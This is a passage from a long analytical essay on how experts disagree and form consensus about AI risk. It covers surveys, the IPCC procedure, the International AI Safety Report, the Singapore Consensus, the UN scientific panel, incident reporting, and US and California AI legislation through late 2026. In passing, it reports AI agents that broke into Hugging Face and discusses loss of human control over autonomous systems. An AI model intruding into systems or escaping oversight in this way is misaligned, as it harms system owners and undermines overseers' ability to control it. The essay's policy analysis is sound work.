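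Defining the group by who answers a survey can bias it. Fisher and Severini point out that people who think human-level AI is a serious possibility are more likely to answer questions about it. In one survey that informed Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run. The AI Impacts sample probably has a different bias. Its organisers think it under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the organisers drew names.

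### Disagreement as a warning

Wide disagreement can itself be a reason to worry. If some nuclear engineers thought a reactor design had a 20% chance of exploding and others put it at 0.12%, a regulator could refuse a licence without knowing who was right. Engineers in a mature field would have tests or a shared theory to bring such estimates closer together. Hinton makes a similar point when he says that people are building superintelligent AI without knowing whether they can coexist with it.

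Engineers already know that reactors can melt down, but comparing AI to a reactor assumes that AI could become uncontrollable, which sceptics doubt. Experts in a young field can also disagree widely about something that turns out to be harmless, so their disagreement shows that they cannot reliably measure the danger, but not that it is large.

Fisher and Severini are more cautious and conclude that people should claim less. They describe long-range technological prediction as "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a field without a shared research framework. Someone who says that transformative AI is inevitable has to show that non-biological intelligence is possible, that long-term trends will continue and that progress will be exponential. Overconfidence could also do harm, because companies and governments that believe powerful AI is inevitable have a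 reason to race to build it.

Both sides should be modest in their claims. A sceptic who puts the risk at practically zero also relies on unproven assumptions, such as that progress will stay gradual or that countermeasures will arrive in time. Modest claims may also justify some action. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. But the median sceptic's estimate for existential catastrophe was well below 1%, so it is unclear how many other sceptics would have agreed.

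## How experts are brought to agree

In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, eight weeks of discussion hardly changed the participants' estimates of the danger. Most procedures for reaching expert consensus help people with different private opinions find statements they can issue together, which is easier than changing their minds. Governments often give this task to an assessment panel, a formally appointed body of experts that reports on the state of knowledge. The best-known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988.

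### The climate panel's procedure

Governments first agree on an outline for each major IPCC assessment. Governments and other organisations then nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists selects the authors. Bommasani, who presents the IPCC as a model for AI, explains that the bureau looks for expertise and a balance of regions, disciplines, institutions and genders. Critics cannot easily dismiss a team chosen this way as representing only one country or school of thought. However, recruiting the team takes time, and a government can decline to nominate scientists whose views it dislikes.

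Outside experts review the authors' first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must consider every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' answers. Review catches many mistakes, but the 2007 assessment still included a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked a council of science academies to examine the whole procedure. Review also makes the assessment less current, because authors have to stop adding new research months before publication.

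The authors keep talking until they find wording they can all accept, rather than voting on their conclusions. If they fail, they may describe the competing interpretations. They express uncertainty in standard terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. They rate their confidence in a finding on a separate scale, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. With these terms, readers don't have to guess what "likely" means, but the terms also encourage authors to concentrate on outcomes they can put a number on.

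Finally, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They can propose changes, and the scientists can veto any that misrepresent the science. A government that dislikes a sentence can weaken the summary by holding out for softer wording. However, governments find it hard to dispute the summary later because they have approved every line. Bommasani cites research that describes this as a "perceived binding force" in climate negotiations. Their approval commits them only to the description of the problem, and the United States could still reject the Kyoto Protocol.

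The IPCC produced six assessments in its first 37 years, or about one every six years. AI changes too quickly for that schedule, and an assessment that took six years would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. One measure of AI progress is the length of the software tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a new UN body, cites a study in which this length doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three to eight times in one year, and at least 1,200 times in six years if the trend lasted.

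### Three attempts for AI

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Under its rules, published in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, Yoshua Bengio, chooses the writers and has the final decision on wording. Governments nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, Bengio decides, and members who still object can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The rules forbid policy recommendations.

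A yearly report is possible because one person has the final say. But Bengio has warned publicly about losing control of AI, so sceptics may wonder whether his judgement affects the result. The choice of contributors partly addresses this concern. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has more than 30 writers, including Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, who have publicly disagreed about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan are both senior advisers. Yann LeCun is not among the writers or senior advisers. The published list of countries that nominated panel members includes China but not the United States.

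Contributors to the first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, said they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", according to Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. For the second edition, in February 2026, the writers narrowed the subject to risks from the most capable systems. As at Asilomar, the narrower agenda gave participants fewer things to disagree about, but it left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which include several of the harms that matter most to one of the camps.

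The Singapore Consensus comes from a conference that Singapore first held in April 2025 and repeated in May 2026. For the second edition, the writers prepared a draft based on the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent work, sent it to all attendees, and revised it after several rounds of comments (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

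They could agree partly because they considered only which technical problems researchers should work on, and the text is explicitly "not a policy document". The 2025 edition had three main subjects: assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems in use. The 2026 edition added a fourth, preparing society for failures that the other three do not prevent. The organisers argue that rival companies and countries can share much of this research with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. Even so, the summary goes a little beyond research by including the claim that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

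The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese, to three-year terms in February 2026. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, shorter briefs on particular subjects will follow, and the next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended a faster schedule, with working groups reporting every six months and publishing extra reports on urgent topics.

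| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who decides the wording | What happens to dissent | What the text covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A bureau, from nominations | Authors, with governments approving the summary | Authors may describe rival interpretations | Climate science, effects and responses |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair picks writers and governments nominate advisers | The chair | Advisers may add a footnote or appendix | Evidence on AI risks, without policy advice |
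| Singapore Consensus | The conference organisers | Writers, after participants comment | Participants can object during several rounds of comments | Priorities for technical research |
| UN panel | The General Assembly | The panel's members | A disclaimer says members need not endorse every point | Evidence on AI's benefits and risks, without prescribing policy |

None of the AI bodies asks governments to approve its text line by line. This saves time and prevents governments from weakening the findings, but it also makes it easier for them to ignore a report they never agreed to.

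The three AI bodies also depend on one another. Bengio chairs the first, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore conference. The Singapore text draws on the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN panel cites it. Goldman's argument about experts who follow one another implies that three documents that agree for this reason provide much less evidence than three that agree independently.

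### How a report words a split

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has to document both consensus and disagreement. Economists disagree, for example, about whether AI will make whole economies more productive, as it has made some individual tasks quicker. The panel concludes that nobody can yet say with confidence, and adds that "Forecasts diverge significantly due to different assumptions about adoption and new task creation." This explanation is useful because it shows officials what to watch, namely how fast companies adopt AI and how many new kinds of work appear. But it leaves out how far apart the forecasts are and how many economists support each one, which an official planning a budget would need to know.

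The panel's wording on catastrophic risk hides the split among its members. They agree that developers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% could both accept that sentence. But they would disagree about whether to adopt the measure in the earlier example, which was worth taking only if the chance was above 5%.

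The IPCC's standard terms would not solve this problem on their own. "Unlikely" covers 0% to 33%, so it would be accurate for both estimates. The IPCC has narrower terms, such as "exceptionally unlikely" for 1% or less, but the authors would have to resolve their disagreement before they could choose one.

Some of this vagueness was deliberate. The panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the panel had been cautious and had required broad scientific consensus for each finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). A panel with such a rule will probably leave out a disputed estimate, even if it is the figure an official most needs.

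In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel smoothed over its disagreements and never explained how much agreement counted as consensus. They also ask why it gave catastrophic risk more space than the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. They found no published declarations of the members' financial interests and no account of how much each donor gave. They also question whether governments could alter the text. The panel partly answers this in the report, where it says it had full discretion over the content. The other complaints are harder to answer without a published record of how the members reached their conclusions.

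### Using a conference to form consensus

Bommasani proposes using NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, to fill the gap he sees in consensus formation. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and he thinks officials would respect a conclusion the conference endorsed. He considers the international summits on AI too political, and cites remarks by two American vice-presidents. In 2023 Kamala Harris told the first summit that governments should address the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole. In 2025 J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

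Bommasani suggests starting with trials that need few resources. A working group could meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track could invite papers that compare conflicting evidence. Debates could focus on unresolved questions, with surveys before and after the conference to measure how much researchers agree. He has in mind questions that depend heavily on technical knowledge. European law, for example, requires companies to test their most powerful models with methods that reflect the state of the art, but researchers have not agreed which methods those are.

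To the objection that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, he replies that researchers already submit papers on AI policy to NeurIPS, that the conference has often broadened its subject matter, and that peer review already helps the field decide what to believe. To the objection that AI researchers are too divided, he replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before the IPCC, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on better measurements or on how to reduce their uncertainty.

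The climate comparison is weaker than it seems. Climate scientists had temperature records and a shared physical theory, so new data could settle many of their disputes. AI researchers have nothing similar for catastrophic risk, and Bommasani accepts that they disagree most about extreme risks. His proposal is more convincing for narrow technical questions. An agreed list of good tests would help a regulator even if the people who wrote it disagreed about whether AI could ever escape human control.

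NeurIPS also depends on AI companies for much of its funding and many of its participants. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage the resulting conflicts of interest with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. A reviewer can withdraw from judging a colleague's paper, but thousands of company researchers could hardly withdraw from a discussion about regulating their employers. Miller's test for a trustworthy consensus requires a socially diverse membership, which suggests including people from outside the industry and outside machine learning.

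Bommasani warns that several bodies seeking consensus at once could divide the field. If NeurIPS and the UN panel recommended different tests, an official could choose whichever was more convenient.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorised agreement" in the 1990s, mainly to describe judges. Judges with opposed theories of justice often agree on how to decide a case, which they can do by leaving the theories out of the judgment. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy. They argued that researchers concerned with near-term problems and those concerned with long-term ones could work together on selected policies while keeping their separate views.

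Incident reporting shows how this could work. Suppose a law required large AI developers to report serious failures to a public agency. People in different camps could each have a reason to support it:

- A researcher who fears losing control of AI would want early warning of events such as the attack on Hugging Face.
- A researcher concerned about present harms would want a record of chatbots that encouraged suicide or produced images of child abuse.
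- A sceptic would want real numbers in place of speculation, and would expect them to be low.
- A developer would want to learn from its rivals' failures before repeating them.

The Singapore Consensus already lists shared incident reporting as a research priority in every area it covers. A company that accepts this as a research priority may still oppose a legal duty to report incidents.

The law would also produce evidence about the dispute, and both sides can support it because each expects that evidence to prove them right. Suppose the sceptic expects one serious loss-of-control incident a year and the worried researcher expects four. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate λ, the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ), which is 37% if the sceptic is right and 1.8% if the worried researcher is right. A year without reports would therefore favour the sceptic by about 20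 to 1. A year with four reports would favour the worried researcher by about 13 to 1.

This works only if companies report nearly everything. If they disclose one incident in five, the expected numbers of reports fall to 0.2 and 0.8, and the chances of a year with no reports are 82% and 45%. Such a year would favour the sceptic's view by less than two to one. A voluntary scheme might therefore keep the support of all the camps without helping to settle their disagreement.

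The agreement could break down when officials write the details. A law that covered only loss of control would offer little to people concerned about present harms, while one that covered every harmful conversation would bring the agency more reports than it could handle. Companies may accept confidential reports but resist public ones. The camps would also disagree about what to do after a serious report, since one might want the system withdrawn and another a routine repair. If they put off that question, the law can pass sooner, but they will have to argue about it during a crisis.

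### The case against seeking consensus

Consensus reports can leave out the most dangerous possibilities. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists had not agreed on how to estimate it. The IPCC stated this omission, but an official who copied down the range could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than another consensus.

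A similar omission would matter even more for AI, because much of the argument for early action depends on outcomes that many experts consider improbable. So far, the AI panels have not ignored these outcomes. The UN panel mentioned catastrophe prominently enough for Tucker and colleagues to object, but it did not estimate the probability.

The need for everyone's agreement also encourages vague wording. Suppose each of 40 members has a 95% chance of accepting a clear sentence, and decides independently of the others. The chance that all 40 accept it is

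0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

If each member has a 99% chance of accepting a vaguer sentence, the chance that all of them accept it rises to 67%. Members of a real panel persuade one another, so the difference would usually be smaller, but a writer facing a deadline still has good reason to choose the vaguer sentence. If only three-quarters of the members had to agree, the clear sentence would almost certainly pass.

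The philosopher Miriam Solomon questions whether scientists should aim for consensus. In *Social Empiricism* (2001), she argues that disagreement often benefits science, because rival theories can each explain some results that the others cannot, and researchers who back different theories explore more possibilities. In later work she warns that group discussion can lead people to withhold relevant information. She also studied conferences at which the US National Institutes of Health tried to settle medical controversies, and found that they usually took place after researchers had largely reached agreement. If conferences on AI follow the same pattern, they will be most successful on questions that researchers have already largely settled, where officials need them least.

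John Beatty, who wrote about the geneticists' misleading report on radiation, and Alfred Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that scientists have a reason to hide their disagreements when the public expects them to be unanimous. A dissenter then becomes an obstacle to the group's authority. They think a minority that keeps arguing should increase trust in the majority's conclusion, because it shows that someone tested that conclusion. De Moragas's model of suspicious voters gave a similar result for a different reason.

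### Ways to keep disagreement visible

Beatty and Moore propose that members accept the majority's conclusion as the group's position if the discussion was fair, while openly reporting who still disagrees. A group can then give an official a usable answer without pretending to be unanimous. The *International AI Safety Report* comes close to this by allowing dissent in footnotes and appendices. But its chair makes the final decision, so readers cannot assume that most of the advisers agree with the report.

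Anyone who publishes a minority view also needs to state how many experts hold it. Without that number, the dissenting argument could mislead readers, as the opposing comments did in Koehler's experiments. The number would help careful readers, though his results suggest it would not remove the distortion completely. The dissenters should also explain what evidence would change their minds, so that officials could fund research that might settle the question.

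Surveys can measure how many experts hold each view. In *How Policymakers Can Get a Rigorous Assessment of Scientific Opinion*, Javeline recommends defining the relevant group of scientists by a published rule, asking all of them or a sample the same questions, and repeating the survey as evidence accumulates. She and her colleagues used this approach to ask 2,329 biologists who had published in leading ecology journals whether people should move endangered species to places with a more suitable climate. The idea was controversial and had little research behind it. Many respondents went beyond yes or no and described the circumstances in which it might work. They didn't have to agree on a common text, so they had no reason to soften their answers.

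A survey can also correct experts' beliefs about one another. A 2022 survey asked language processing researchers for their own views and for their guesses about their colleagues' views. They greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that making systems larger would solve the field's important problems. Researchers who misjudge what their field thinks may keep quiet about an opinion that most of their colleagues share.

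But people answer surveys quickly and without hearing objections, and the results still depend on the wording and on who counts as an expert. Surveying researchers before and after a debate, as Bommasani suggests, would show whether discussion changed their views. If an anonymous survey of a group found much more disagreement than its public statement expressed, that would suggest members had felt pressure to conform.

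Publishing more disagreement may make action less likely, because even a small dissenting minority reduced public support in Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment. A panel that wants governments to act therefore has a motive to present its members as more united than they are. Historians later found that the geneticists of 1956 had done this.

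## What governments did with united and divided advice on AI

Since 2023, AI researchers have issued joint warnings, argued publicly over bills and occasionally recommended the same rule. Comparing their advice with what governments did next gives a rough test of the claim that agreement among experts leads governments to act and disagreement keeps them from acting.

### One sentence about extinction

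On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

People with very different views could sign the short statement because it gave no probability, date or cause of extinction and proposed no measures. Someone who wanted governments to license AI companies could sign it, and so could someone who only wanted more research. The signatories therefore agreed on a priority but not on a policy. The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, had agreed on how to contain experiments while disagreeing about the danger.

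Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed several steps towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the warning. "These scientists and experts have called on the world to act," he said. Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as the uniform view of experts. The consensus was smaller than he perceived. LeCun had not signed the statement, and the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that some of the executives giving warnings "stand to make more money if regulatory barriers are erected".

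UN Secretary-General António Guterres's proposals led first to an advisory body and then, in August 2025, to a scientific panel on AI. He also welcomed the idea of an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but governments have not created one.

Britain announced a summit on AI safety a week after the statement. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was already interested in the subject, having met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement appeared. At Bletchley Park that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate and to meet again, but accepted no limits on what companies could build.

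The United States went further. While researchers were openly divided, President Biden signed a binding order that required developers to report safety tests of very large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Researchers were still divided then, so the change of president explains the reversal better than any change in expert opinion.

The statement's effect on any of this is hard to isolate because ChatGPT had made AI famous six months earlier. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and a similar number in May and June 2023. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. The extinction statement came out during the second survey, so the results cannot separate its influence from ChatGPT's.

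The European Union's AI Act began even earlier, with a European Commission proposal in 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in 2024. The Act binds companies that sell or use AI in Europe and places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Legislators adopted it despite disagreement about catastrophic risk, but most of the Act deals with uses such as hiring and policing, which they could regulate without deciding whether AI could cause extinction.

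### California's two bills

California legislators received divided advice on Senate Bill 1047, a binding measure meant to prevent catastrophes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit plans for preventing catastrophes to the state attorney general. The attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled.

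Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the bill. LeCun opposed it, as did two other prominent researchers, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. The legislature passed it anyway. Bustamante, in a European legal bulletin, gives the votes:

- The state Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May 2024.
- Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, weakened it in August after advice from industry, dropping a planned state office for advanced models and the penalty for perjury.
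- The Assembly passed the weaker version by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9.

Opposition in the Senate grew even though the bill had become milder. The public campaign against it had grown over the summer, and more senators may have heard the objections.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. To override him, supporters would have needed two-thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, six more than the bill had received there. The scientific dispute had not stopped the legislature from passing the bill, but it may have influenced Newsom's decision to veto it.

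Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill as policy, without claiming that scientists disagreed about catastrophe. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The bill applied to models that were expensive to train and required a great deal of computation. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used the model in a risky setting.

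Two of these complaints call for opposite changes, since covering small models would broaden the law and exempting basic functions would narrow it. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener said the governor was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that the veto message made the bill sound stricter than it was. By his reading, the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

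Newsom's stated reasons may not have been his only ones. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* describes "staunch resistance" from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024). CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked the governor and said the bill would have endangered California's position as the global centre of innovation. Newsom noted near the start of his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047* cites the same figure as a reason why the veto was a setback for the whole world (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024). Fear of losing those companies would have given Newsom a motive for the veto even if every scientist had supported the bill.

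Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed more than a dozen bills on narrower AI risks in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, so he was not rejecting AI regulation in general. He also announced a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, a critic of the bill, to help the state develop "workable guardrails". Choosing Li looks like the behaviour Sarewitz described, in which officials pick convenient experts. But the group's report, in June 2025, favoured more disclosure by developers, incident reporting, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers.

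Wiener reshaped a new bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. Large developers must now publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine companies up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it does not create the liability for harm that SB 1047 would have imposed.

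Division therefore appears to have delayed California's law by a year and narrowed it to the questions on which the camps could agree, much as the 1963 treaty left out underground nuclear tests. Newsom signed SB 53 while researchers were still divided about catastrophe, which is further evidence against the strong form of the claim.

It is less clear that agreement on policy caused the law to pass. SB 53 required much less of companies than SB 1047 would have, which made it easier for experts to support and gave companies less reason to fight it. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. The lighter requirements could have led to both the experts' agreement and Newsom's signature, even if he never read their report.

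### A ban that only consensus could lift

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published another joint statement. The signatories wanted governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures and called the signatories a bipartisan coalition. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama.

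Disagreement about the danger now helps developers, who usually need no permission to build a more capable system. Under this proposal, they would have to wait for a consensus on safety, so disagreement would keep the ban in place. To lift it, sceptics would have to persuade most of the worried researchers, which the adversarial collaboration suggests would be difficult.

The proposal also gives people who want to keep the ban a reason to increase disagreement, as tobacco companies did to avoid regulation. It does not specify who would decide whether a consensus existed or whose views would count.

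In the months after the statement, American federal policy moved in the other direction. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report, lists the goals of a framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 as protecting children, holding down electricity prices, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI, with no mention of superintelligence.

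In September 2026, eleven months after the statement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar bill. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. The existence of an agency is easier to verify than a scientific consensus, but the bill's definition of superintelligence is harder to apply. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several of the definition's criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured computer systems without permission. If any one of these were enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face might already qualify. It is unclear whether the statement influenced the bill, because that attack and other incidents happened between the two.

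### Warnings from inside the companies

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human control, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter urging their companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Specialists' objections did not deter the government, which wanted the technology for itself, as it had with the hydrogen bomb.

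The same government restricted AI companies without waiting for experts to agree. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and offer the model in restricted tiers. No joint statement by scientists had asked for these measures. The officials did not need a new law because they could use powers they already had, as the National Institutes of Health could in 1976.

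On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at the start (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the blogger Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and Jack Clark, both founders of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

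Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees who signed asked for preparations for a slowdown, not an immediate one. This made the letter easier to sign, since an employee who thought a slowdown would be premature could still want the means to carry one out. It also made the request easier for officials to satisfy without restricting anybody, since paying for research into monitoring would meet much of it.

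The number of signatures does not show how much agreement there was. It leaves out people who read the letter and declined to sign, and the companies employ many thousands of people. A survey of all their employees would measure opinion better.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why company leaders might want a slowdown and still not begin one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both carry on. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company therefore does better by carrying on, whether its rival slows down (4 rather than 3) or carries on too (2 rather than 0).

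In this example, the two companies can agree completely about the danger and still race. A fine of more than 2 for carrying on would make slowing down the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. A single government's fine would not apply to foreign competitors, which is one reason to seek an international arrangement. The real situation is probably less stark, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each voluntarily delayed some work by several weeks.

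Agreement among company leaders grew in September. Amodei published an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to control the pace and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Later that month Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Pachocki, Clark and other researchers on how quickly AI might automate research. Their agreement deserves some weight by Miller's test because the group combined academics with scientists from rival companies. Their agreement did not persuade sceptics such as David Sacks.

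Within days of the essay, Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. WPXI reports that he considers the industry crucial to global competition and the American stock market. These reasons do not depend on whether scientists agree about the danger.

### Congress and the voluntary accord

Several members of Congress tried to pass AI legislation before the November 2026 elections. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with two leading Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune. People with knowledge of the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who had left with a warning of catastrophe. If they were right, one person's resignation influenced these senators more than a letter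 with over a thousand signatures. But Coxon's warning came after the letter and the attack on Hugging Face, which may have led senators to take it more seriously.

Two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus among politicians as elusive. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections had essentially passed.

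On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies promised to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems. The accord is voluntary, like the Bletchley Park declaration and unlike SB 53. It may have been a response to the industry's leaders, who had earlier asked for more control over the pace of AI. It may also have been a way to avoid a law, because members of Congress could now say that companies were already dealing with the problem.

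States continued to make binding rules. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. New York adopted a law on large AI developers that December, and Illinois has since passed its own law, SB 315. In *Making AI policy*, Grossmann interviewed a political scientist who found that party politics and the capacity of state institutions influence which states adopt consumer protections for AI. These factors have little to do with whether scientists agree.

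### After the midterm elections

Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. The question combined the two, so the result is poor evidence of how much voters cared about catastrophic risk. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking of data centres near their homes.

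The most detailed proposal with support from both parties was the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced in June. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Experts who had agreed on the law could still disagree about whether a particular risk was imminent, and a secretary who wanted to wait could cite those who said it was not.

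Company leaders increasingly asked for binding rules. On 30 November Amodei said the government should have the power to pause development, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Hours later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Brockman had given millions of dollars to a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules, so it is unclear which laws he would support.

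Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a similar warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and Hinton's opinion that Congress had "maybe a year" to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by asking how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry.

Some politicians described experts as more united than they were. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders said most scientists believe that AI smarter than humans could arrive in the very near future, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The word "could" makes this hard to disprove, but the AI Impacts survey does not show that most scientists expect such AI that soon, because researchers' forecasts shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded. Like Guterres in 2023, Sanders relied on the warnings of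 prominent scientists and did not mention the colleagues who disagreed.

Even a Congress convinced by these warnings would struggle to pass a law that Trump opposed. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome delaying tactics, and that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. If all of them supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach a vote, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

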